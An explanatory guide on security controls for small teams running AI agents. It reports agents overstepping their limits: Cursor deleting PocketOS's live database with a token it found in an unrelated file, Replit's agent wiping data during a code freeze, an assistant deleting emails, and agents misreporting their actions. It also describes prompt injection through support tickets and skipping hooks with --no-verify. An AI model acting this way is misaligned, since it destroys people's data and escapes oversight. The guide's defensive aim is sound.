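# Minimal security controls for small teams running AI agents

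## How a small team's AI agent gets its access

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, carries them out through tools and acts on the results. A chatbot only returns text, but an agent can also edit a file, run a command, change a setting in a cloud account or send an email. Large companies can protect agents with security staff and management software, but many small teams run the same agents with neither. Minimal security controls are the protections a small team can set up cheaply, mostly with accounts and software it already has: keeping passwords and keys out of the code, giving each agent its own login with limited permissions, isolating the agent from the rest of the machine, keeping backups, and recording and reviewing what the agent did.

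All of these controls deal with the agent's access, meaning the files it can open and the outside services that accept its requests. On a small team, often nobody has decided what that access should be. Once a developer installs and starts the agent, it can use most of what the developer can.

### A five-person company

Copperbeck is a fictional company whose five employees make appointment-booking software for dental clinics. They keep their code and the history of every change on GitHub, a code-hosting service. The product and its customer database run in an Amazon Web Services (AWS) account. Nobody at Copperbeck works on security full time.

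Each of the five has a coding agent on a laptop. A second agent works in the company's automated build system, which tests the code whenever someone proposes a change and publishes the new version once a colleague accepts it. This agent comments on proposed changes and repairs failing tests. GitHub offers a similar agent as a hosted service. *AgentLogs* (2026) is a dataset of sessions from that service. The agents it describes search and edit files, run commands, open pull requests (proposed changes that colleagues can review) and reply to comments, and a developer can start one by mentioning it in a comment. Copperbeck's third kind of agent answers support tickets from the clinics.

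| Agent | Can read | Can change | Can send |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent, one per laptop | Every file its user can open, saved logins included; every code repository and cloud resource those logins reach | Files on the laptop; code on GitHub; the live servers and database, if its user has a cloud login | Code and comments to GitHub; data to any website |
| Build agent | The code; proposed changes and comments; the keys that the build job uses | Code awaiting review; the published product, if the job holds the key for publishing | Comments on GitHub; requests to any website |
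| Support agent | Tickets and attachments; clinics' records; help articles | Ticket status; bookings; refunds | Emails to anyone who writes in |

Most of the first row came about by default, but Copperbeck's staff chose most of the last row, since somebody had to connect the support agent to the ticket system and the customer records.

### The path of one action

Suppose Ruth, a developer at Copperbeck, asks her coding agent to fix a bug that makes appointment reminders go out an hour late, and to upload the fix to GitHub. Most coding agents then follow broadly the same cycle. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes it for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

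1. Ruth types the task. The harness, which is the software around the model, puts it into a longer text called the prompt. In Codex the prompt also contains standing instructions, a list of the available tools and a note of the folder in which the agent is working.
2. The harness sends the prompt to the server that runs the model. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, which is a structured request such as "run this command in this folder". At this point nothing on the laptop has changed.
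3. The harness compares the tool call with its permission settings, then runs it, refuses it or asks Ruth. Claude Code, the coding agent from Anthropic, is read-only by default and asks for permission before it makes changes.
4. The harness adds the output of the tool call to the prompt and queries the model again. This can happen hundreds of times for a single request, as the agent opens files, edits them and runs tests.
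5. Once the tests pass, the model requests the command `git push`, which uploads code. The harness starts Git, an ordinary program that developers used long before there were AI agents, and Git looks up the GitHub login that Ruth saved on the laptop months ago.
6. GitHub checks the login and accepts the code.

In the fifth step, Git finds and uses the login just as it does when Ruth types the command herself, and the model never receives it. An agent that can run Git can therefore use any login Git can find, even if the team never gives the agent a password. In the fourth step, Codex resends the whole conversation with each request, including the contents of files the agent has opened. If one of those files contains a password, the password also goes to the model's server.

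The last step combines two checks that people often confuse. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a research review, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) separate authentication, which establishes who is making a request, from authorization, which determines whether the request is allowed. GitHub does both when it confirms that the login to Ruth's account is genuine and that Ruth may upload to this repository. Neither check establishes whether Ruth wanted this particular upload. Surapani and colleagues argue that this should be checked at each tool call, because a broad login granted at the start lets all later calls proceed without that check.

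### Secrets, tokens and scopes

The saved login in Ruth's example is a secret, which is a value such as an API key, password or private key that grants access to whoever holds it. An API key is a long string that one program sends to another instead of a password. Copperbeck has dozens of secrets, including the database password, the key for its AWS account and the key for the language model it pays to use. Each developer also has an SSH key, a file that proves their identity to GitHub and the company's servers.

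Many of these secrets are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them, from any machine, until they expire or someone revokes them. If a stranger copies the GitHub token from Ruth's laptop, the stranger can use it from another country while Ruth keeps using it at her desk, and she may notice nothing. An SSH key works in a more elaborate way, but a thief who copies an unprotected key file gets much the same result. For this reason, *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026), a proposal for a safer kind of agent login, groups SSH keys and tokens as "bearer secrets".

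A stolen token lets a thief do only what its scope permits, meaning the actions it allows and the resources it covers. GitHub, for example, issues two kinds of personal access token, which developers use in place of a password on the command line. According to GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens*, the older "classic" kind grants access to all repositories in every organization its owner can reach, plus the owner's personal ones. The newer "fine-grained" kind can be limited to selected repositories, with separate permissions for actions such as reading and changing code. Neither kind can give more access than its owner has, so a token with an administrator's scope gives no administrative power if its owner is not an administrator.

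Least privilege means giving an account only the access its task needs, for only as long as it needs it. If Copperbeck wants an agent to draft release notes from one repository, the agent should get a token that can read that repository, can't change anything, and expires when the job is done. Ruth's classic token would also work and is already on the laptop, which is a large part of why teams so often don't follow the principle.

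### Why the agent starts with its user's access

Laptop operating systems attach most permissions to the user account. A program that Ruth starts runs as Ruth and can open nearly any file she can. This works tolerably well for a text editor, because its developers decided in advance what it does with those files. It works less well for an agent, because the agent's next command depends on text it has just read.

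Ruth's saved logins are among the files she can open. Her SSH key is in one folder under her home directory and her AWS login is in another, and the command-line programs for these services look there without prompting her. Ganesan lists the credentials that agents typically pick up this way: an SSH key, a GitHub personal access token, a cloud login and a token for npm, the registry where developers publish JavaScript packages.

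Secrets also travel through environment variables, which are named values that a program passes to the programs it starts. Developers often store keys in them as an easy way to keep the keys out of the code. Ruth's terminal passes its variables to the harness, and the harness can pass them to every command the agent runs. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026), a paper on the security of coding harnesses, describes commands that receive AWS and OpenAI keys because the harness removed nothing. OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration* page for Codex describes a setting that passes on no variables or only a short list, and a filter that drops any variable with KEY, SECRET or TOKEN in its name. That filter would miss a variable called `DATABASE_URL`, which can contain the database password.

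How much of this access the agent keeps depends on the product and its settings. According to OpenAI's *Codex* documentation, Codex has no network access by default and runs in a sandbox (an environment enforced from outside the agent that limits its access to files, processes and the network). The sandbox typically confines it to the current project's folder. Under those defaults, the upload in Ruth's example would need her approval. Claude Code also has a sandbox for the commands it runs, but according to Anthropic's documentation, it is off until the user turns it on. Even then, the default settings restrict reading much less than writing, and a command can still read credential files because the sandbox has no built-in list of credentials to block. Permission prompts help, but the University of Vermont's *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing* guide warns its staff that once a user approves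 a prompt, or the agent runs a shell command, the agent can reach authentication keys and protected data on the computer.

An agent's access changes considerably when it moves off the laptop. When a developer runs Claude Code as a hosted cloud session, it works on a copy of the code in an isolated virtual machine. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) explains that the GitHub login never enters this machine. A separate server adds the login to the agent's outgoing traffic, and the agent can reach only the repository in which the session began. So Ruth's agent inherits her access largely because she runs it on her laptop.

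Inherited access also makes it harder to tell who did what. An agent using a personal access token acts as the person who created the token, so when Ruth's agent deletes a branch of the code, GitHub attributes the deletion to Ruth. If the colleague who set up the support agent gave it his own AWS key, the agent's database queries and his own appear under the same name. Ganesan calls this missing attribution, one of the paper's four classes of credential failure. A service can usually distinguish the agent from the person if the agent has its own account, but the default setup on a laptop doesn't create one.

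Ganesan gives three reasons why this matters more for an agent than for Ruth, who has had the same access all along. The agent starts other programs that its own safeguards do not monitor. It works at machine speed, with no person checking each step. It also reads text from strangers as part of its job, and some of that text may contain instructions.

### Prompt injection, MCP servers and skills

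Prompt injection is text in material the agent reads that the model follows as if it were an instruction from its user. For example, a ticket to Copperbeck's support agent might ask about opening hours and, further down, tell the assistant to email another clinic's patient list to a given address. The model receives the ticket and the company's own instructions in the same prompt, and it may ignore the line or act on it. In *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026) call the attack indirect when the attacker plants the text in something the agent will fetch, such as a web page or document, and direct when the attacker can add to the user's own input. An indirect attack requires no access to the agent, so anyone who can write to Copperbeck's support address can attempt one. Surapani and colleagues point out that an inbox is both something the agent has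 permission to read and a source of hostile instructions.

In 1988 Norm Hardy described the underlying problem as a "confused deputy", a program that "serves two masters and carries some authority from each" and cannot keep the two apart. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* applies the idea to coding agents, where one master is the person who installed the agent and the other is whatever document or tool description the agent last retrieved. The attacker in the ticket example has no login to Copperbeck's customer database but doesn't need one, because the support agent has access.

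How much harm an injected instruction can do depends on the agent's tools, and teams can add tools easily. The most common way is to install an MCP server, a program that offers tools to an agent through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that Anthropic created. Copperbeck might install one that lets the coding agent search and update the support tickets. Anthropic's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* introduction explains that such a server runs either on the user's device or on the internet, and that the user has the same permissions through it as on the outside service. The protocol has spread quickly, with its software kits passing 400 million downloads a month by July 2026, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026).

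An MCP server usually needs its own credentials. Ganesan cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers in which 88% required credentials and 53% relied on fixed API keys or personal access tokens. Only 8.5% used OAuth, a standard under which the outside service issues a token with limited scope and lifetime after the user approves the connection. OAuth tokens are also bearer tokens by default, so a thief can use one until it expires. A server on the laptop may also run outside the agent's sandbox. Bolin notes that the Codex sandbox covers only the built-in tool for running commands, so MCP servers must enforce their own limits. In Claude Code, local MCP servers run with the user's full access.

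A skill is an installable bundle of written instructions and scripts that extends what an agent can do. It can be as simple as a folder with one text file. Copperbeck might write a skill for publishing a new version, with a checklist and a script that updates the version number, or download one from a stranger. According to Agent Skills, the site for the open format, an agent reads only each skill's name and description at startup, reads the full instructions when a task seems to match, and may run the included scripts. A downloaded skill can therefore give the model text written by a stranger and put that stranger's code on the laptop, where it may run with Ruth's access.

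### What the company has, and what a platform would add

Copperbeck already has a code host that can issue narrow tokens, a cloud account that can create separate logins and store backups, a password manager for its secrets, and its agents' built-in settings. It lacks an orchestration platform, which is a central system that launches agents, issues their credentials, enforces policy on their actions and collects their logs. With such a platform, Ruth's agent could receive a login for one task instead of using hers. A checkpoint between the harness and GitHub, which Surapani and colleagues call a policy enforcement point, could check each request against the company's rules before letting it through. The platform would also record each action under both the agent's name and Ruth's, though Surapani and colleagues find few documented deployments that reliably trace every important action to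 a person and keep it within what that person delegated. Copperbeck has to build a minimal setup, which is a rougher version of these controls made from the tools it already has.

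## What has gone wrong with agents in use

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use to run their reservations and payments, in nine seconds. Jer Crane, the company's founder, published an account the next day, and Railway, the cloud company that hosted the database, later published its own. The accounts differ on some points, but in both, several separate things had to go wrong before PocketOS lost its data.

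### How PocketOS lost its database

The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, describes this chain of events:

1. The agent was working on a routine task in staging, a copy of the product that developers use for testing. It ran into a mismatch between credentials and set out to fix the problem by deleting a volume (a virtual disk) at Railway. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
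2. It needed a token to do this, so it went looking and found one in a file unrelated to its task.
3. PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web domains. The token also allowed every other operation on Railway's API, the interface through which programs send Railway commands, and one of those operations deletes volumes.
4. The agent sent a single delete request. Railway carried it out immediately, with no confirmation step.
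5. The volume held the live database. Railway kept the volume's backups in the volume itself, so they disappeared as well, and the newest copy that PocketOS could still restore was three months old.

The next morning, customers arrived to collect their cars, and the rental companies had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping the companies rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

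PocketOS had put safety rules in its project settings, and Cursor's standing instructions told the agent not to run irreversible commands unless the user asked for them. But the model received these rules only as text in its prompt, and nothing outside the model enforced them. When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it listed the rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. That message circulated widely, but it is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because the model wrote it afterwards, in reply to a question. Railway published the same delete request and confirmed that the token had the broadest access available, so the main facts don't depend on the agent's message.

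Crane and Railway disagree about whether a narrower token was possible. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens could not be restricted at all. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, lists tokens for a whole account, one workspace or one project, and says a user can limit a project token further to one environment, such as staging. He concedes that the page for creating tokens did not make the choice obvious, and that the easiest way to create one produced the broadest kind. These tokens differ in which resources they reach but apparently not in which operations they allow, so a project token for managing the live site's domains might still have been able to delete the site's database.

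Railway could restore the data because it also keeps disaster backups at another site. Crane had alerted the company publicly within ten minutes, but more than 30 hours later he still did not know whether recovery was possible. Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* that Railway restored the data within 30 minutes once Crane was in direct contact with its chief executive, Jake Cooper. Other customers can't count on this. In *Database Recovery*, a thread on Railway's help forum, the user persone950 asked for the return of a database that someone had deleted by mistake, and Railway's support bot replied that the company does not recover data lost to users' own actions.

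Two inexpensive precautions could have protected PocketOS. If nobody had left the token in a file, the agent would not have had the login it used, and if the company had kept a recent copy of the database with another provider, it could have restored the data itself. Only Railway could fix the way its API handled deletions. Its web dashboard already delayed deletions for 48 hours so that users could undo them, and Railway added the same delay to the API after the incident.

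### From 253 reports to 72 cases of harm

Establishing which failures are common takes more than one case. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) collected 253 incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026, then rebuilt some of them as experiments. Their system, ROGUE-AI, uses AI agents for most of this work. The agents search the web for reports and compare each one with the most detailed source they can open, such as a company's own analysis or a security advisory.

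In that comparison, the researchers confirmed 168 records as they stood and corrected another 76, usually in a number, a date or the name of a model. Seven remained unconfirmed, and two conflicted with their sources. One of those two was a story from October 2026 about a Swedish reality series. The newspaper *Aftonbladet* reported that a production company had let an AI agent into its server, where the agent deleted a fully edited season. Outlets abroad repeated the claim, including Tom's Hardware in *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*. *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reported that the broadcaster, TV4, had investigated and found that human error was to blame and no AI was involved. TV4 also said that a backup had failed, so a working backup would have saved the season whoever deleted it.

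Retellings of the PocketOS case contain errors too. Smith (2026) writes in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* that the agent found an AWS key, but it was a Railway token. The AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), lists significant data loss, but Railway recovered the data. A small team that based its controls on either account might protect the wrong key or misjudge the damage.

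After verification, Wang and colleagues had 244 incidents. They kept those in which an action that the agent chose had caused the harm and which they could reproduce without training a model. They dropped cases where the vendor's own infrastructure had failed, or where the agent's owner had used it maliciously. This left 199 eligible incidents:

- In 72, an agent caused harm in the wild, meaning outside any test or demonstration.
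- In 89, researchers demonstrated an attack on a product that was already on sale or in use.
- Another 28 happened while AI companies were evaluating their own models.
- The remaining 10 were attack campaigns against agents that security firms and others described in threat reports.

The 72 documented harmful incidents matter most to a team deciding what to protect, because in each one somebody using an agent, or somebody affected by one, lost something. A demonstration shows that an attack can work, not that it has harmed anyone. Of the 89 demonstrations, 88 involved an attacker and 76 were prompt injections, whereas 62 of the 72 harmful incidents had no attacker and only 2 were prompt injections. Data loss was the most common harm, with 32 incidents, followed by data disclosure and agents escaping their containment, with 10 each.

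Wang and colleagues also gave each incident a single root cause:

| Cause | Incidents, of 72 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong target | 23 | The agent acted on the wrong database, folder, recipient, account or amount |
| Unchecked authority | 21 | The agent took a high-impact step that a human process would have confirmed or limited |
| Goal overreach | 10 | The agent went outside its task to reach its goal |
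| Instruction disregard | 7 | The agent broke an explicit rule from its user |
| All others | 11 | Various, including the 2 prompt injections |

Claude Code ran `terraform destroy`, a command that removes cloud servers, on the wrong target and took down the live systems of the company DataTalks.Club. In a series of cases that the researchers classify as unchecked authority, coding agents uploaded internal screenshots to public repositories from employees' accounts. In another of the 72 incidents, a user told an AI personal assistant to propose deletions without carrying them out. The assistant lost that instruction when it condensed its record of the conversation, and went on to delete over 200 emails.

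The table understates how much the agents' access contributed to the incidents. When a report gave several causes, the researchers counted only the one closest to the agent's decision. Under this rule, PocketOS would probably count as a wrong target, because the agent deleted the live volume while working on staging. The count would then leave out the overbroad token and the misplaced backups. The labels are also partly a matter of judgment. When another model labeled the 72 incidents without seeing the first labels, its labels matched them on the root cause in 55 incidents and on whether there was an attacker in 66. Even if the researchers had recorded attacks as accidents in all six cases where the labels differed on attackers, 56 accidents would remain.

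### Rebuilding the Replit deletion

An incident report can describe the damage correctly and still be wrong about its cause. Wang and colleagues test the reported cause by rebuilding an incident twice, once with the hazard identified in the report and once without it. In their main example, from July 2025, a coding agent from Replit, a company whose service builds and hosts apps, deleted the live database of a business called SaaStr. The user had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the system, and had repeatedly told the agent not to change anything without permission. Replit's chief executive confirmed the deletion. According to the report, the underlying problem was that the agent's development work used the same database as the live site.

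In the rebuilt version, a user asks an agent to repair a broken search feature during a code freeze. The project's documentation mentions that testing and the live site share one database. The tests begin by recreating a table in that database, so an agent that runs them to check its repair wipes 1,206 live records. The second version, which the researchers call the matched control, is the same except that the tests create their tables in a temporary database, so running them cannot destroy live data.

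For a given model *M*, the researchers define the effect of the hazard as a difference between two probabilities:

τ_M = Pr[*h* | do(*H*)] − Pr[*h* | do(¬*H*)]

Here *h* is the harm, in this case the loss of live records, and *H* is the hazard, the shared database. "Do" means that the experimenters set the hazard themselves instead of observing where it occurred. If the model causes harm more often with the hazard than without it, τ_M is above zero and the report's explanation holds for that model. The comparison is fair only if the two versions differ only in the hazard, so a program compares their files, tools and prompts. A model from a different vendor also reviews each rebuild to check that ordinary work leads to the hazard and that nobody has added pressure or hints that were not in the report. After each session, ordinary code inspects the database to determine whether harm occurred,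 because agents often misreport what they did.

Agents wiped the live records in about half of the sessions with the shared database and in none of the 15 control sessions. The shared database therefore accounts for the loss in the rebuild, though results varied widely. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna destroyed nothing in 60 further sessions. The researchers also ran the scenario three times in each of two commercial products, Codex with GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and in both the model asked for permission because of the code freeze. Replit has also changed its product. Its documentation now describes separate databases for development and the live app, with ways to restore each.

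### How often models repeat the mistakes

Wang and colleagues built 108 such replications from 96 incidents and ran five models through each version three times. The table gives the share of sessions that ended in harm.

| Model | All replications | Matched controls | No attacker | Any attacker | Untrusted instructions, such as prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 18% | 0% | 20% | 16% | 7% |
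| GPT-5.6-sol | 25% | 0% | 24% | 26% | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19% | 1% | 26% | 13% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 31% | 1% | 31% | 32% | 22% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33% | 0% | 29% | 37% | 28% |

The models repeated the reported mistake in 18% to 33% of sessions, compared with at most 1% in the controls. Outside the controls, every session included conditions that had already led an agent to make a mistake. The figures therefore measure how often a model makes the mistake once its task leads to such conditions, not the chance that an agent will do serious damage during ordinary work.

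Whether an agent causes harm depends much more on the trap than on the model. Differences between replications explain 75% of the variation in harm, while differences between the five models explain 2%. All five caused harm in 18 of the replications, and none did in 51. A newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, did somewhat better, causing harm in 12% of sessions on the 63 replications it completed, compared with 15% to 35% for the other five on the same replications. But a small team will usually gain more by removing the hazard, for example by giving the tests their own database, than by switching between models of this kind.

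The agents rarely recognized the danger. Wang and colleagues had a model read the transcripts of 164 harmful sessions from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. In 64 of them the agent had already read output revealing the hazard, but it never named the hazard before acting. The researchers also returned to the harmful step in 208 sessions, changed one thing at a time and let the same model choose again. In 118 sessions at least one change removed most of the harm, and in 94 of those the task had asked for the step or the agent had never seen the hazard. Most of the mistakes the researchers could explain therefore came from agents doing their assigned work where that work was dangerous.

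Wang and colleagues also state that they reproduced the harm in 89% of their replications, but in the main runs the five models reproduced it in little more than half. The researchers then reproduced it in another 23 with older and weaker models, and in 16 more after repairing the rebuilds. Some of the reported mistakes are therefore ones that these five models no longer make, but three runs per model are too few to rule out any particular mistake. Even if none of a replication's 15 sessions caused harm, the true harm rate could still be up to about 20%.

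### Do accidents outweigh attacks?

Of the 72 harmful incidents, 62 had no attacker, but a different catalogue has a more even balance, which suggests that small teams have reason to guard against attacks as well as accidents from the start. For *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) searched 17 kinds of source and merged 602 candidates into 487 records of events disclosed from 2022 through 2026. The registry contains 92 real-world attacks and 87 accidents that did actual harm. A generative AI system itself took the action in 44 of those attacks and 34 of those accidents.

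Much of the disagreement probably comes from what each group counts. Some of the registry's attacks targeted an AI system that itself did nothing. Wang and colleagues leave out agents whose owners used them to do harm, and they list 10 attack campaigns separately from their 72 incidents. Including those campaigns gives 62 accidents and 20 attacks, still about three to one. However, one campaign may have many victims, and Kumar and colleagues give a whole malware campaign a single record, the same weight as one company's lost database. Neither ratio therefore measures how many people each kind of failure has affected.

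Neither catalogue can yield a failure rate, as Kumar and colleagues stress, because nobody knows how many times agents ran, including all the times nothing went wrong. They give an example of how misleading the raw shares can be. Among their records of generative systems that acted, harm occurred in 8% of those where a person had to approve important actions and in 54% of those where the agent was fully autonomous. The 8% doesn't measure how well approval works, because it reflects who reported the cases. Of the 25 records with approval, 23 were vulnerabilities or demonstrations that researchers had published before anyone was hurt. The other two, one attack and one accident, both caused harm.

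The registry also depends heavily on a few publishers. About 24% of its records of generative systems that took actions involved real harm, but excluding the ten websites that supplied the most records raises the share to 40%. Kumar and colleagues disclose that their employer sells security products for agents, which could have influenced what they collected and how they labeled it.

Reporting bias probably favors accidents over attacks, partly because accidents are easier to notice. PocketOS's customers found out about the deletion the next morning because their bookings were gone. If an attacker had used the same token to copy the database, the bookings would still have been there, and PocketOS might never have learned of the theft. In Wang and colleagues' catalogue, data loss is about three times as common as data disclosure, but some of that difference may exist only because people notice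 missing data more readily than copied data. Of the 76 prompt injections that researchers demonstrated, 44 disclosed data, so the attacks known to work are often ones that victims would be slow to discover.

Bug reports also point toward accidents, though they have their own bias. Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, identified 547 confirmed safety failures in the public GitHub issue trackers of coding tools and found that the most consequential arose during ordinary tasks, not from deliberate misuse. But users go to an issue tracker when a tool malfunctions, and someone whose token has been stolen may not suspect the tool. Reported accidents have also increased quickly. Wang and colleagues count 13 eligible incidents without an attacker in 2025 and 77 in the first ten months of 2026, while incidents with an attacker rose only from 50 to 59. This could mean that agents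 fail more often, or that more people use them and more journalists write about their failures.

The rebuilt incidents avoid part of this problem because the researchers know how many sessions they ran, but the result again depends on the comparison. Accidents caused more harm than prompt injection with all five models. When every kind of attack is included, however, the harm rates for GPT-5.6-sol, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash are slightly higher with an attacker than without one, largely because malicious add-ons often succeeded.

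Simulations can also make an attack look weaker than it is. Twelve replications of published prompt injections at first caused harm in only 2 of 180 sessions. Some of the original attacks had relied on details that the reports left out, such as an interface that automatically loads images, which sends data to the attacker. When the researchers restored such details and reran eight of the attacks, between zero and four of them worked on each of the five models. To check the simulation of accidents, the researchers also ran ten deletion and publishing scenarios in Codex and Claude Code. Each product caused harm in 3 of 30 sessions, all in the same scenario, and the same models did about as badly in the simulation. This is some evidence that the simulation is realistic, but nobody ran the other replications in a commercial product.

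For a team like Copperbeck, the most serious documented gap is letting a coding agent reach live data. Coding agents account for 67 of Wang and colleagues' 199 eligible incidents, more than any other kind of agent, and for 21 of the 25 in which an agent acted on the wrong target. At PocketOS and Replit, the conditions for the loss existed before the agent started work: a token that could delete the live database, backups that disappeared with it, and tests or development work that shared the live data. Copperbeck can check its own systems for all of these in an afternoon.

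There is much less evidence about agents like Copperbeck's support agent. Only 5 of the 199 incidents involve agents that deal with customers, too few to tell whether such agents are safe or whether thefts through them go unnoticed. Copperbeck's agent reads messages from strangers and can email anyone who writes in, so the company should not treat the small number of incidents as a reason to give it access to every clinic's records. Limiting that access reduces the damage from both mistakes and attacks. In the rebuilt incidents, limits that the researchers enforced outside the model prevented most of the harm.

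## Keeping secrets out of repositories, configuration files and transcripts

The agent that deleted PocketOS's database found the token it needed in a file. Git copies any secret stored in a code repository to every developer's laptop, to the build system and to any agent that works on the code, and if the repository is public, anyone can download it. The main protection is a secret scanner, a program that searches text for strings that look like passwords or keys, then warns someone or blocks the change that contains them.

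### How a scanner recognizes a secret

The most reliable way to scan for secrets is to look for known formats. For example, many AWS key IDs begin with `AKIA`, and GitHub's classic tokens begin with `ghp_`. Some formats also include a checksum, a few characters calculated from the rest of the key, so a scanner can dismiss a string that only resembles a key. Detectors for particular services found 55.4% of the leaked secrets counted in *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), an annual report on secrets on public GitHub by GitGuardian, which sells secret scanning.

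A database password has no fixed format, so scanners also measure how random a string looks. The usual measure is Shannon entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is each distinct character's share of the string. The name `reminder-service` repeats several letters and scores about 3.1 bits per character. The string `k7Qz9XvT2mLp4RwB` is the same length but has no repeated characters, so it scores 4, the maximum for 16 characters. A scanner flags strings above a threshold, often only when the surrounding text also suggests a secret, such as a variable named `password`. This method can flag harmless strings and miss real secrets. Git's long commit identifiers look random but don't give access to anything, while a weak password like `dental2026` scores about 3.1, the same as `reminder-service`.

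Once a scanner finds a possible secret, it can check whether the secret still works by sending a harmless request to the service that issued it. This helps a team decide what to fix first. But a scanner can't test a password if it can't identify or reach the system the password opens. GitGuardian found that 46% of the leaked secrets it rated critical had no such check, so a team shouldn't ignore a secret just because the scanner couldn't confirm it.

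Some secrets come in two parts, such as the key ID and secret key of an AWS login. According to GitHub's *Secret scanning detection scope*, GitHub detects the pair only when both parts are in the same file. If a coding agent writes them to separate files, GitHub raises no alert.

### Where to run the scan

Ruth saves a change in Git by making a commit, which stays on her laptop until she pushes it to GitHub. Copperbeck can scan for secrets before the commit, at the push, or later, over everything already in the repository.

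A secret is easiest to remove before the commit, because the developer only has to delete a line. The usual tool is a pre-commit hook, a script that Git runs before creating a commit and that can block it. Open-source scanners such as TruffleHog can run this way. However, each developer has to install the hook on each laptop, and a person or an agent can skip it by adding `--no-verify` to the command. An agent can also run a scan itself, using a tool in GitHub's MCP server. But as GitHub (2026) describes it, the agent scans when a user asks, so this check depends on the user asking and the agent following the request.

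A code host can scan pushes on its own servers, which covers every laptop and agent. GitHub calls this push protection. According to GitHub's *What is push protection?*, it blocks a push that contains a recognized secret until the developer removes the secret. By default, anyone who can write to the repository can override the block by giving a reason, such as that the secret is only for tests. An agent using Ruth's login may be able to do the same. If the team has turned on push protection for the repository itself, each override creates an alert, and the team can restrict who may override.

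GitHub's push protection reduces leaks only of the credential types it covers. For *GitHub Repos Exposed 543,699 Credentials. Nobody Revoked Them* (2026), Truffle Security, the company behind TruffleHog, scanned a snapshot of 224 million public repositories and tested the credentials it found. The company estimates that push protection roughly halves the rate at which recognized types reach public code. But 51.8% of the credentials that still worked were of types that GitHub doesn't block by default, including MongoDB logins and Google API keys. GitHub deliberately leaves out the Google keys because Google uses the same format for map keys, which are meant to appear in web pages, and for keys that let the holder run up a bill on its Gemini models.

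Neither check finds a secret that is already in the repository. Git keeps earlier versions of files, so scanning only the current ones misses a key that somebody deleted last year. Copperbeck should scan the full history once at the start, then fix what it finds. GitHub needed nine months to clear more than 20,000 alerts across 15,000 of its own repositories, but a company with a handful of repositories could reasonably hope to finish in days.

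The cost depends on the code host and whether the code is public. The table is based on the hosts' documentation, including GitLab's *Secret push protection* and Atlassian's *Secret scanning*, which covers the self-hosted version of Bitbucket.

| Where the code is | Included | Paid |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub, public repository | Scanning, and push protection for each user, on by default | Not needed for these features |
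| GitHub, a company's private repository | A report on leaked secrets, with the Team and Enterprise plans | Continuous scanning and push protection, through an add-on called Secret Protection |
| GitLab | Scanning in the build system, after the push | Push protection, in the Ultimate plan only |
| Bitbucket Data Center | None | Scanning and notifications, with a Data Center license |

When GitHub (2025) opened Secret Protection to the Team plan, it charged $19 a month for each active committer, so Copperbeck would pay $95 a month if all five employees commit code. A cheaper setup is to run an open-source scanner in a pre-commit hook and again in the build system to catch anything the hook missed. The build system scans only after the push, so it can't prevent a leak, but it can report one within minutes.

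### How often secrets leak

GitGuardian counted 28.65 million new secrets in public GitHub commits in 2025, 34% more than in 2024 and the largest yearly increase it has recorded. Public commits grew faster, by 43%, so secrets per commit fell by about 6%. About 3.2% of commits with Claude Code as a co-author leaked a secret, compared with 1.5% of all public commits.

Small percentages add up over many commits. If each commit has the same chance *p* of leaking a secret, and the commits are independent of each other, the chance of at least one leak in 50 commits is

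1 − (1 − *p*)⁵⁰

This gives a chance of about 80% at a leak rate of 3.2% and 53% at 1.5%. In practice leaks cluster, because a team that writes keys into its code tends to keep doing it, and clustering lowers both results. Suppose one team in five is responsible for all the leaks. If the average rate is 3.2%, that team leaks in 16% of its commits. It will almost certainly leak within 50 commits, but the other four teams never will, so the chance for a team picked at random is about 20%. If the average is 1.5%, the careless team leaks in 7.5% of its commits, and the chance for a random team is again about 20%. Strong clustering can therefore remove nearly all of the difference between the two results. GitGuardian found secrets in only 5.6% of the public repositories it monitored, which is some evidence of clustering, although many of those repositories may contain very few commits.

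The two percentages are also less reliable than they appear. Dividing GitGuardian's 28.65 million secrets by its 1.94 billion commits gives 1.5%, which suggests that the baseline counts secrets, not commits that contain them. A commit with three secrets would then count three times. The 3.2% average for the year is higher than the figure for the worst month in the same report, August, when GitGuardian counted 31 secrets per 1,000 Claude Code commits, or 3.1%. An average can't be higher than its highest month, so the two figures must come from different counts.

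Even if the figures are right, the comparison doesn't show that Claude Code causes leaks. Its commits were about twice as long as others for much of 2025, so the rate per line of code may have been similar. Its users may also have less experience, or build products that need more keys. By December, Claude Code's rate had fallen to 13 secrets per 1,000 commits, about the same as for people working alone. GitGuardian, which profits when customers worry about leaks, itself warns against treating the gap as a simple failure of the tool, because a developer still decides what to accept and push.

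### Configuration files and private repositories

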